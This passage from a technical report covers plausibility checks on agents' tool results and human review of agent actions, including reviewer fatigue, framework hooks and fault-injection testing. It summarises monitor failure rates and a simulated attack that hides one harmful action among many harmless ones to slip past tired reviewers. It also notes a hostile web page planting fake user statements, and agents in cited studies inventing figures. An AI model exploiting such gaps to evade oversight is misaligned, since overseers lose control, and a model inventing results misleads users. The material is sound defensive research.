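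A harness can do that arithmetic in one line of code. Estimating *q* is harder, and a check's measured record is probably a better basis for it than the model's confidence. These tests also concerned the models' own predictions, so they don't show how well a model would estimate the chance that a tool is wrong.

### Approving an action and judging its data

Most approval prompts ask whether the agent may do something, which is a different question from whether the data behind the action is true.

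Suppose a customer closes an account and asks for the remaining balance. The billing tool returns a copy of last week's balance, $480. The customer has since spent $432, so the true balance is $48. The agent proposes to refund $480 to the customer's card, and a reviewer sees a prompt to approve it. The customer asked for a refund, the card is the right one, and company policy allows it. The amount also matches the balance on the screen, because both come from the same tool result. A careful reviewer could approve this refund, and the company would lose $432.

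To catch the error, the reviewer has to ask whether the balance is really $480. That requires different information:

| What to show | In this case |
|---|---|
| The user's request | Close the account and refund the balance |
| The raw result | Balance $480.00, last updated seven days ago |
| The failed check | The balance must be less than a day old |
| The action that depends on it | Refund $480.00 to the customer's card |
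| A way to test it independently | The account's list of transactions, from the payment system |

Adding up the transactions takes a minute and gives $48. The reviewer should see the raw result because a model's explanation can make a wrong conclusion look sound. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) had an agent investigate uncertain cases from a simulated payment service. The agent was right in 65.0% of cases, compared with 71.7% for the simple classifier whose work it was reviewing. In most of their disagreements, the agent had replaced a right answer with a wrong one, each time with a coherent rationale.

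Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the display matters. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions about actions that an agent proposed, half of which broke a restriction set by the user. In one scenario, the user wanted an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows several steps earlier. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

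| Display | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact arguments of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

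Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step, which only reorganised it, may have made no difference, because the 95% interval for its effect runs from 20 points fewer forbidden approvals to 4 points more. Only 20 people used each display, and they were probably more alert than usual because half of the actions were forbidden. They also judged whether an action was allowed, not whether its data was true. Still, a short prompt hides a false balance just as it hides the origin of an attachment. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the forbidden actions.

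### The procedure

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that an agent pause before a consequential action, give a person structured information, and continue only after an explicit, recorded decision. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, adds that every escalation needs a named owner and a defined event that restarts the work. For the refund, a harness could proceed as follows:

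1. It pauses before the refund. Work that doesn't depend on the balance can continue.
2. It saves the state of the task, including the exact refund proposed, so that the agent can resume hours later.
3. It sends the case, with the information in the "What to show" table, to a named person who can look up the account and has the authority to stop the refund.
4. The reviewer accepts the balance, corrects it, rejects it or asks for more evidence.
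5. The harness records the verdict, the reviewer's name, the time, the evidence, and the exact balance and refund that the verdict covers.
6. Before the agent resumes, the harness checks that neither the balance nor the refund has changed. If either has, the old approval no longer counts.
7. If nobody answers by the deadline, the harness treats this as a refusal and tells the user that the refund is on hold.

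The sixth step matters because reviews can take hours, and the customer may spend more of the balance in the meantime.

If an agent treats silence as refusal, a payment can't go through just because nobody read the request. Anthropic's coding agent works similarly. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user. If it is running without an interface and can't ask anyone, the process ends. Where a delay could do more harm than an error, a developer may need a different default, but should choose it in advance and record each use.

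### How much work the flags create

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day and 1% of the results are wrong. At the rates Panthi and Abdelfattah measured for their detector (79.6% detection and 1.39% false alarms), a harness would flag about 217 results a day, of which about 80 would be wrong. A person spending three minutes on each flagged result would need about 11 hours to review them all. The detector would also miss the other 20 wrong results.

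More reliable tools would reduce this work less than one might expect, because most flags are false alarms. If only 0.1% of results were wrong, reviewers would still get about 147 flags a day and spend more than seven hours checking them to find eight errors. Banks already have this problem. Sharma cites an industry estimate that teams investigating financial crime spend about 27% of their working hours on false alarms.

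It helps much more to send a person only the flagged results that irreversible calls depend on. Anthropic's figures for calls through its API suggest that about 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, or 80 of the 10,000. If each relied on three earlier results, a person would need to review flags on only 240 results. That would mean about five flags and 16 minutes of review a day, assuming these results are wrong as often as the rest.

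OpenAI reports a similar reduction for approvals of actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model that decides whether OpenAI's coding agent may act outside its sandbox, a restricted area where it can work freely. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, manual approval would have interrupted a user for 720 of them. The reviewing model allowed 713 of those and denied seven. The agent found another way to proceed after four of the denials, so only three actions reached a person.

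Such a filter also makes mistakes that no person sees. In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases where the agent overstepped its instructions, the reviewing model caught 90.3% and missed the rest.

### Whether people catch the errors

Two well-known problems make human review less reliable than it appears. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes automation bias, in which people accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many prompts stop paying close attention. Approval fatigue resembles alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore real alarms after hearing many false ones.

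The developers of coding agents have published some figures. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from the 93% in its earlier article. This doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, so they do object when they consider a decision properly. (A plan also gives them more to disagree with.)

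Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is stronger evidence. Testers rejected about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. However, Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Reviewers would probably do better with a flag that names a specific problem than with a stream of routine prompts.

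In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who used a coding agent to complete short programming tasks and had time to investigate. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but contained a silent defect. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions, yet participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

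In almost all of these tasks, participants did some checking beyond the supplied tests, but often the wrong kind. One program was supposed to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 tasks and fixed it in 26 of those. They fixed it in only 2 of the other 36. Some of this difference reflects skill, but it is still a good reason to give reviewers a specific test instead of asking them to look carefully.

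Programming skill also mattered more than familiarity with AI. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, though these groups had only six and seven people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A company should therefore choose a reviewer who knows the subject, such as someone from billing to check the refund.

A display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a set of three user studies, tested an interface that listed an agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

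### A model of a tired reviewer

If people become less careful with every review, sending them more cases could let more errors through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulation. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until reaching a set capacity. Each further review then lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. Turan applied this to 125 actions by a coding agent, which a language model had scored for risk, and varied how many of them went to the reviewer:

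| Capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, escalating every action is worse than escalating about two thirds of them. On the same curve, one person with a capacity of 25 would catch only about 29 of the 80 real errors among the 217 daily flags in the earlier example.

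These numbers shouldn't guide a real staffing decision. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and states that the main result follows from that assumption. The simulated reviewer never rests and, unlike Anthropic's testers, starts out perfect. The best shares are also high because the set is mostly difficult cases that the risk scores couldn't separate well. The simulation does show that the best amount of review depends on how quickly reviewers tire, which a company can measure for its own staff.

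Turan also tested whether reviewers agree on which actions are risky, using a language model to play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Characters with different attitudes to risk will naturally disagree, so the score is weak evidence of how much real reviewers would.

An attacker could also exploit reviewers' fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a policy that escalated 88% of routine actions let the harmful one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A policy that escalated 26% stopped every such attack that used fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

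### Making each review count

The most direct remedy is to send reviewers fewer, better-chosen cases. A harness can run a second check on anything the first one flags, and escalate to a person only when the cost rule favours it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%. The second was probably better at identifying its doubtful cases. Jarmak describes a 2025 study by Kale and colleagues in which selecting cases for review raised detection of covert misbehaviour by about 15% compared with spreading reviewers' attention over everything.

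Grouping flags can save more time because one fault can cause many of them. For example, a server may ignore the same filter on every call. If 40 flags come from the same tool and the same failed check, a reviewer can examine a few and give one verdict on the cause for all 40. A wrong verdict would then affect the whole group, so it should contain only results that failed in the same way. None of the studies above tested grouping.

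The harness shouldn't hold all doubtful results for review at the end of a task, because later steps may build on them. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated when to ask for confirmation by weighing the time an interruption takes against the time needed to find an error and redo the work. In a study of 48 people supervising agents, they compared this approach with a single confirmation at the end. Tasks took 13.54% less time with intermediate checks, and 81% of participants preferred them.

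Seeded test cases show whether reviewers are still paying attention. The harness occasionally sends a result it has deliberately corrupted and records whether the reviewer catches it. It must ensure that approving the test case never triggers the real action, as Anthropic did in its experiment. The catch rate gives the developer a value of *h* for the escalation rule and shows when reviewers need a break.

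Telling reviewers how they did may also help. When Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, though practice may explain some of this. The effect of a single warning seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed half of the silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. That last group had only six people, so this is weak evidence for using regular test cases rather than occasional reminders.

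Finally, the harness can have the reviewer make their own judgement before it shows the agent's. People are more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own, a tendency called anchoring. For the refund, the screen would show the transactions and prompt the reviewer to calculate the balance before showing the agent's figure of $480. A reviewer who has just calculated $48 will almost certainly notice the difference.

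Jarmak describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos that tested this approach and similar ones on 199 people. Unlike explanations, these methods reduced over-reliance on the AI, though they didn't eliminate it. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, and participants gave the most effective versions the worst ratings. Reviewers who dislike a step may look for ways around it, so a developer should require an independent answer only when a mistake would be serious.

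## What agent frameworks provide and what they leave to developers

Agent frameworks mostly leave these checks to developers. The major frameworks let developers run their own code on tool results, and they can pause for human review before a tool call, but their documentation describes no built-in test of whether a result is plausible. With the partial exception of UiPath, developers must also write the code that brings in a person when a result fails a check.

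### Where a developer can check a result

Unless a developer intervenes, a tool's result goes straight to the model. Dev Leader's *Tool Approval and Human-in-the-Loop in Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026), a programming blog guide, describes how Microsoft's framework by default runs the tool an agent requests and returns the output to the model before the application's own code can step in.

To check a tool's result before the model receives it, the developer registers a function that runs after the tool. In OpenAI's *Guardrails*, this function is an output tool guardrail, which can pass the result on, replace it with a message or stop the run. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK (software development kit) provides a hook that can add a note to the result or replace it. Google's *Types of Callbacks* describes an equivalent function in the Agent Development Kit (ADK). Microsoft and LangChain provide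 middleware, code that wraps each tool call and can change what the model receives.

With any of these, a developer can withhold a value or attach a warning, but has to supply the test. The documentation's examples mostly cover other uses. OpenAI's sample guardrail checks for text that resembles a secret key, Google's example adds a note that Washington, D.C. is the capital of the USA, and Anthropic suggests using its hook to log file changes.

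A developer also needs to know what happens when a check fails. In Anthropic's SDK, a hook that runs before a tool call blocks the call if the hook times out. But if a hook that checks results crashes or times out, the model normally receives the result anyway. A setting makes the SDK report crashes to the model, but not timeouts. In Google's ADK, if the checking function returns an empty object, the model receives it as the tool's result and may take it to mean that nothing was found. Sethi and colleagues' tests suggest that an explicit error is safer.

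Frameworks do more to handle tool calls that fail with an explicit error. Google's *Reflect and Retry plugin for ADK* retries failed tool calls, but a developer has to extend it to recognise an error inside an apparently successful reply. GitLab's bug report *Tool error propagation differs on a per tool basis* describes such replies in one of the company's agent systems, where many tools catch their own errors and return them as ordinary text. The harness logged these calls as successes, and its search for error messages didn't recognise the text.

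Model Context Protocol covers the connection between the harness and its tools, whichever framework runs the agent. Its 28 July 2026 version recommends, but does not require, that the receiving program validate tool results before passing them to the model. The only test it specifies is whether a result matches the tool's output schema, which the tool's author may leave out. A server can also label its tools as read-only or destructive, but these labels do not indicate whether a tool's results are reliable.

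### When the agent pauses for a person

Model Context Protocol recommends that there always be a person in the loop "with the ability to deny tool invocations". It also recommends showing users a tool's inputs before the call, but it has no matching recommendation for the outputs.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a sequence that other frameworks broadly share. When the model requests a tool that needs approval, the run pauses before the tool executes and returns its saved state. The application approves or rejects the call, then resumes the run from that state. Microsoft also leaves the application to collect the person's answer and pass it back. OpenAI's sample code approves every pending call in a loop, so if a developer copies it unchanged, the run will pause but no one will review the calls.

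OpenAI also says that applications built with its SDK don't inherit the reviewing model that its coding agent uses, and it tells developers to add review and enforcement to their own harness. The advice appears in a passage about cybersecurity work, but an agent built with the SDK to issue refunds would also lack that review unless its developers added it.

Several frameworks let a developer make the pause conditional, but the documented conditions concern the call's arguments. In Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools*, an agent needs confirmation for reimbursements above $1,000. That rule would let through the mistaken $480 refund described earlier, because nothing in the call shows that the balance is a week old. (Google's feature is also experimental and doesn't work with ADK's database storage for sessions, which is awkward if a review takes hours.)

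Pausing every refund for review would catch this one if the reviewer checked the balance. A comment in Microsoft's *Tool approval* advises developers to require approval every time in production. But the reviewer would then see many correct refunds, with no sign of which one relied on an old balance.

Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* describes a ready-made handler that pauses the agent before it calls any tool that isn't on an allow-list. An optional trust mode lets a person approve a tool for the rest of the session. Someone who trusts a refund tool after checking one balance won't be asked to approve later refunds based on other balances, unless the developer has excluded that tool from trust mode.

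The five larger frameworks differ in what they cover:

| Framework | Results that the developer's code can check | Calls that can pause for a person |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Function tools, but not hosted tools or the built-in computer, shell and patch tools | Tools the developer marks |
| Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK | Built-in tools and tools connected through Model Context Protocol | Some tools by default, and any call for which a hook returns "ask" |
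| LangChain | Tools whose calls pass through the developer's middleware | Tools the developer lists |
| Google ADK | Tools that finish without reporting an error | Tools the developer marks |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Function tools | Functions the developer marks |

The gap in the first row matters because web search is one of the hosted tools, which run on OpenAI's own servers. In Yang and colleagues' tests, agents adopted plausible errors from search more often than from any other tool.

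UiPath, a company that sells software for automating office work, comes closest to combining automated checks on tool results with human review. UiPath's *Custom guardrails* (2026) describes rules that a developer can attach to a tool's inputs or outputs. The developer chooses whether a match makes the platform log the event, remove selected fields, block the tool or escalate to a person. For example, a rule could send a customer record to a person if the address field is empty.

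This only partly contradicts the claim that frameworks leave result checking to developers. The developer still writes every rule, one tool at a time, and has to install an app for reviewers before escalation works. The rules test individual text, number and true-or-false fields, so they could catch a missing address, but the guide describes no rule for checking that an order's prices add up to its total.

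### Joining a result check to a pause

In the other frameworks, a developer can get a similar effect with two functions. One runs after each tool and records whether the result passed its checks. The other runs before an irreversible action and looks up that record. For the refund, the code might look like this:

```
relies_on = {"refund": ["get_balance"]}
record = {}                              # saved with the task

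after_tool(call, result):
    key = (call.tool, call.account)
    record[key] = (result, "not checked")
    problem = check(call, result)        # none if the result passes
    record[key] = (result, problem or "passed")
    if problem is exact:  return error("Withheld: " + problem)
    if problem:           return result + warning(problem)
    return result

before_tool(call):
    for tool in relies_on[call.tool]:
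        evidence = record[tool, call.account]
        if evidence is missing or not "passed":
            if ask_person(call, evidence) is not "yes":
                return error("A reviewer did not approve this")
    return run(call)
```

Suppose the balance tool returns $480, last updated seven days ago. The check allows balances up to a day old, so the first function records a problem. An old balance can still be right, so the harness passes it on with a warning instead of withholding it. When the agent proposes the refund, the second function finds the problem and pauses. The reviewer sees the refund, the raw result and why the balance was flagged. If the balance had been an hour old, the refund would have gone ahead without a review.

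Each record starts as "not checked", so if the check crashes or times out, the refund will still pause, even though the model may receive the result. The refund will also pause if the agent never looked up the balance.

OpenAI's example marks a tool as always needing approval. With that setting, the simplest approach is to pause every refund and let the application approve those whose balance passed the check.

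When an agent resumes after a conditional pause, LangChain rechecks the condition for the pause. If the condition no longer holds, the tool runs and LangChain ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. A refund that a person had rejected could still go through if the record that the condition depends on changed during the review. The harness should keep that record fixed until it has applied the reviewer's decision.

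LangChain also warns about sending several answers together. If one is invalid, the tools for the others may run while their requests still appear to be waiting. Answering those requests again runs the tools a second time, so a refund tool would pay the same refund twice.

Anthropic provides a more direct link, but to its automated reviewer rather than a person. The model that approves actions in its coding agent doesn't receive tool results, but in the TypeScript version of the SDK, a result hook can send that model a short note about a result, for example that a balance failed its freshness check. Developers shouldn't copy text from the result into the note, because a hostile web page could contain a fake user statement, which the model may treat as the user's real intention.

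### Why frameworks don't check results themselves

Frameworks probably leave plausibility checks to developers because plausibility depends on what the application does. A price of −$40 is probably a mistake in an order but may be correct in a refund, and a framework's author doesn't know which one an application handles.

Schemas could supply some of this knowledge, but they rarely state constraints. Model Context Protocol's proposal to widen its output schemas allows conditional rules, so a schema could require a tracking number whenever an order's status is "shipped". But JSON Schema, the language these schemas are written in, has no arithmetic and applies only to the result. Even a detailed schema therefore can't require that prices add up to a total or that the customer number match the one in the request.

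Another reason is that using the count identity by default would turn a search with three conditions into seven requests. The application's owner may have to pay for each one, and many APIs have rate limits.

False alarms probably also discourage framework authors from including checks. Users notice when a check interrupts them for no reason but often miss a wrong result that nothing flagged, so authors will hear complaints about a mediocre check but may hear very few about a missing one.

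These are good reasons not to build in a universal plausibility check, but much weaker reasons to leave out checks that require no knowledge of the application. For instance, the parameter check raises no false alarms if the API's published list is complete. These reasons also don't explain why most frameworks have no built-in way for a failed result to start a review, since each developer could decide when to use it.

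### How much could be standard

Of the 84 API operations that Dip and colleagues reviewed, all allow the parameter check, and 61 also allow at least one exact check on the result:

| Kind of operation | Operations | Allow an exact check on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Search or list | 43 | 43 |
| Look up a record by its ID | 16 | 5 |
| Other reads | 9 | 4 |
| Count or aggregate | 7 | 6 |
| Write | 5 | 0 |
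| Move through pages | 4 | 3 |

The full coverage of searches is encouraging because discarded filters affect searches most. The figure for writes is zero partly because the researchers didn't count reading a record back after changing it. A framework could generate some of these checks automatically, but it would need to know which record field corresponds to each filter in the request, and the API's parameter list may not show that.

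Frameworks already offer typed tools with a strict parameter schema, as in ordinary function calling, and these come close to the parameter check. In Dip and colleagues' tests on real APIs with one misnamed filter, agents gave wrong answers 28.6% of the time with typed tools and 21.0% of the time with the parameter check.

A better schema can also prevent mistakes before any check runs. The people-search tool's original description named only one of the 18 accepted departments, and none of the twelve models ever chose a valid one. When Li and colleagues listed the accepted departments in the schema, failures fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89.

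The agents were very unlikely to solve this problem by trying other values. When they searched for people in information security, they tried `security`, `cybersecurity` and `infosec`, but the accepted term was `it`. Li and colleagues examined 94 full runs that ended with an empty result. The agents tried a different value in 11 of these runs and never found any records. In 41% of the 94 runs, they told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% they invented a figure.

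The drop from 88 to zero is for a single parameter, which the researchers chose because the server enforced a vocabulary that its documentation didn't fully list. There was much less to gain for two parameters whose descriptions already listed the values, where failures fell from 9 of 178 to 1 of 176. Another service's language field listed no values, but every model used the standard codes, such as `en`, so there was nothing to fix. A list in the schema therefore helps most when the accepted terms are hard to guess.

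Listing a parameter's allowed values in the tool's schema can also keep a model from substituting a less specific value. Once the car-listing tool's schema included `cpo`, the models stopped sending `used` when the task called for certified pre-owned cars. But models still sent an unlisted value in 3 of 395 calls, so a validator has to enforce the list.

### What each group can change

API providers are in the best position to fix a schema because they know every value their server accepts. They can also reject unknown parameters and return different replies for "no matches" and "this filter is not supported here".

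In Li and colleagues' tests, all 113 rejections from the Monid validator named the faulty parameter and listed its permitted values, so an agent could correct its request. All 14 rejections from the vendors contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400", which leaves an agent to guess what was wrong. Model Context Protocol also lets a server ask for more input before it completes a call. A people-search service could use this to ask which department the user means instead of returning zero results.

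Frameworks could turn on the parameter check for every tool that publishes its parameters, and extend result checks to hosted tools. They could also treat a result as unchecked if its check crashes, and let a result check refer the result to a person, as UiPath has done. The reviewer should then see the result, the reason it failed, and the proposed call.

Making it easy to hide parameters that a task doesn't need would also help, because each extra parameter gives a model another chance to send a value that the server misreads without reporting an error. When Li and colleagues showed models all twenty parameters of one search tool, two models filled in a field whose value they couldn't know, such as a page marker, in every call, while five others never did.

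Developers can already write a few rules for the tool results behind hard-to-reverse actions and have the agent pause when a result breaks one. They know which actions those are and what a believable balance is in their own business. If the framework's checks don't cover a hosted tool, a developer can often call a similar service through a function tool instead, and the framework will then run the developer's check on every result.

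## Testing the checks before relying on them

If a check raises no flags, it may have found nothing wrong, or it may have silently stopped running. To tell which, a developer can use fault injection, as in the experiments described earlier, on a test copy of the system.

### Injecting the faults

Suppose an agent refunds customers' balances, and a test account holds $48. A test could go as follows:

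1. Put a small program between the agent and its tools. It lets the balance lookup run, then changes the reply to $480. The account still holds $48, so other tools can still return the truth.
2. Include loud and silent faults, some that affect one call and some that affect every call.
3. Run the same tasks without faults, at least twice each.
4. Run the whole set with the checks off and again with them on, using the same faults.
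5. For each run, record whether the fault reached the agent, whether a check flagged it, and whether the final answer was correct, wrong or an abstention. Also count false alarms and any repeated payments, bookings or messages.

For the balance lookup, the four kinds of fault might be:

| | First call only | Every call |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | A timeout, then $48 | "Permission denied" each time |
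| Silent | $480, then $48 | $480 each time |

A harness can handle one kind of fault well and another badly. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested remedies on the weakest of its five agents. Retrying raised the agent's passes on timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10, but with every remedy it handled only 3 or 4 of 10 out-of-date results properly. A developer who tested only timeouts would have thought retrying was enough.

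Testing for silent failures of write operations requires a different kind of fault. The program has to discard the change and return a success message, to imitate a booking system that reports a change it never made.

The program that injects faults needs testing too. Before collecting data, Kraishan confirmed that it never altered a clean run, that each fault occurred exactly once, and that corrupting a reply did not change the environment's state. In Dip and colleagues' tests, the server reports which fault is active, and the run won't start if it is the wrong fault.

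A fault that works correctly may still never reach the agent. Kraishan's timeouts occurred in 99% of the trials meant to have them, but the missing-tool fault occurred in only 71%, because some agents never called the tool. Kraishan excluded the trials where the fault never occurred, while Kaynar and colleagues kept 118 such runs among their 2,100. Keeping them makes faults look less harmful, but excluding them leaves a set of tasks that depends partly on the agent's choices. Reporting the results both with and without these runs is safest.

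In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, each eligible step has its own chance of a fault, so long tasks will look less reliable partly because they contain more faults. At 10% per step, a task with five eligible steps has a 41% chance of at least one fault.

### Comparing with clean runs

Kraishan's agents reported problems in 58.8% of trials with a silent fault and 26.8% of clean ones, so the fault accounts for only about 32 percentage points. Clean trials can also contain real errors, such as a failed login, which Kraishan left out of the 26.8% because reporting a real error isn't a false alarm.

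Comparing the final state of the environment also requires a baseline. Two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, ranging from 41.7% to 84.4% across models. Runs with timeouts matched a fault-free run 59.6% of the time, only 3.7 percentage points below that baseline. Without the baseline, timeouts would seem to spoil about 40% of runs. Of Kraishan's four faults, only the missing tool clearly made a difference, lowering the match rate to 39.9%.

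Kraishan's measure is strict because it counts a single different field as a mismatch. Mazumder and Lia repeated 36 scenarios with stored tool replies and got the same pass or fail result every time. A developer should therefore measure variation in the outcome their own test uses.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injects a fault into a task only if the agent has already solved that task in a clean run. This removes many failures unrelated to the fault, but it also removes harder tasks, and an agent may have solved a task once by luck.

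### What the agent had seen

He and colleagues also recorded whether the agent had seen evidence against the false result. In one test, a simulated airline's tool reported that it had changed a reservation when it hadn't. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs:

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before relying on the report | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 |
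| Never | 57 |

In 84 of the 101 runs, the agent had no contrary evidence to ignore when it first relied on the report. A harness that reads the reservation back would supply that evidence. In the other 17 runs, the agent already had the evidence, so the harness would probably need to block the false claim.

Checking only the final message can also miss earlier errors. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent relied on the false report but no longer endorsed it at the end. He and colleagues recommend recording separately whether the agent avoided the error, later changed its position, and undid any harm.

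### Grading the runs

The developer should use ordinary code to grade the answers where possible, for example by comparing a reported balance with the true one. A person or a language model usually has to judge other outcomes, such as whether the agent warned the user. For those, the developer can have two judges grade the same runs and measure how well they agree.

Raw agreement can mislead when one label is very common. If two judges each labelled 95% of runs "fine" at random, they would agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

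κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here *p_o* is the share of runs on which the judges agree, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

Kaynar and colleagues had two models sort 216 runs by type of behaviour, such as retry loops and drifting from the goal. The models agreed on 67% of the runs, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.58. When the same models compared the final answers with the truth and sorted them into correct answers, fabrications and honest failures, they agreed on 94%, with a kappa of 0.91. The researchers therefore based their results on the answers rather than the types of behaviour.

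Simpler labels can help when there is no correct answer to compare against. Kraishan first used three labels for the agent's response: it didn't react, it acknowledged the problem, or it noticed the problem and explained it away. Agreement between a person and the judge model (kappa) was only 0.47, mainly because they disagreed about the last two labels. Combining those two raised kappa to 0.69.

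Two judges can also agree and both be wrong, so a developer should compare some of their labels with careful human grading. He and colleagues did this for a model that judged whether agents had relied on a false result. The model wrongly reported reliance in 5 of 32 clean runs and in 16 of 20 runs where a fault had occurred but the agent hadn't relied on it. In the faulty runs, it had apparently detected a problem with the result and attributed the problem to the agent.

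This bias is a serious problem for testing checks, because good checks produce more runs where the agent handles a fault properly. The judge would count many of these successes as failures, so the human-graded sample should include such runs.

### Faults the designer did not expect

A developer who writes both the checks and the test faults will tend to choose faults the checks were built to catch. Dip and colleagues' harness left 1.7% of answers wrong on the faults they had designed it for. On six fault types they wrote after freezing the method, it reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. The second test used no model, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

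Correct answers also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%, so a developer who counted only correct answers or only wrong ones would misjudge the harness.

The results for each type, with 36 queries apiece, show how much the average depends on which faults somebody chose:

| New fault | Results flagged | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches word stems instead of exact values | 0 | 32 | 32 |
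| Negated queries leave out empty fields | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Part of the data times out | 36 | 20 | 0 |
| Some records count twice | 15 | 36 | 21 |
| Tied records go missing | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| The search index loses information | 35 | 35 | 0 |

The harness answered 74% of queries wrong on the word-stem and double-counting faults, and none wrong on the other four. Running more queries with the same six faults would make the 24.5% figure more precise, but the developer needs to test more types of fault to learn how the harness handles faults outside those six.

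Someone who hasn't seen the rules should write some of these faults. In Panthi and Abdelfattah's test, detection fell sharply on faults written this way. The developer should also freeze the checks first and write down the expected results. Dip and colleagues recorded 39 predictions for their planned experiments, and 26 were correct. One of the incorrect predictions was that at least 50% of answers would be correct when an API's documentation gave the wrong date format, but 2.9% were.

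### How many clean results are enough

Suppose a check raises no false alarms on 25 correct results. This is encouraging, but a check with a 10% false-alarm rate would do the same about 7% of the time.

In general, if the true rate is *f*, the chance of no false alarms in *n* independent correct results is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

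f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact numbers of trials:

| Correct results with no false alarm | True rate is below |
|---|---|
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Dip and colleagues' count identity held on 25 live queries, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 11%. In another test, it raised no false alarms on 49 correct answers, which lowers the upper limit to about 6%. But those answers came from at most 30 different tasks, so the real limit is probably higher.

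A check with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5% will still fail a test of 300 results about 78% of the time, because it will raise at least one false alarm. With one false alarm, the developer would need about 475 results to show a rate below 1%, and with two, about 630. The developer should choose the number of results in advance, because adding results until the check passes makes a bad check more likely to pass.

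*KinyaMed* (2026), a paper on specifying a language dataset, allows for this by requiring at least an 80% chance of passing. If the true rate is 0.5%, it requires 2,470 cases, compared with 368 if no events occur. (The second figure is higher than 299 because the paper uses a stricter, two-sided test.)

The same arithmetic applies to detection. Mazumder and Lia use ten scenarios for each type of fault, and even a perfect score on ten is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

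All these figures assume independent results. Three hundred orders from one shop on one day may share the same currency, software version and unusual discount, so a rule that is right about one will tend to be right about the others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses a standard correction, which divides the number of results by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

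Here *m* is the average number of results in a group, and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. Three hundred results then provide about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the limit on the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to about 3.4%.

The effect can be much larger, as in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance. It has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and results within a rule have a correlation of about 0.9. This gives a design effect of about 40, so the benchmark provides only about as much information as 130 independent questions. A developer should therefore collect clean results from many tools, accounts and days rather than hundreds from one place.

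### What to log and when to test again

Once the agent is in use, the log should let a developer reconstruct what happened to each result:

- The request, the time, and the raw reply before the harness changed or withheld anything
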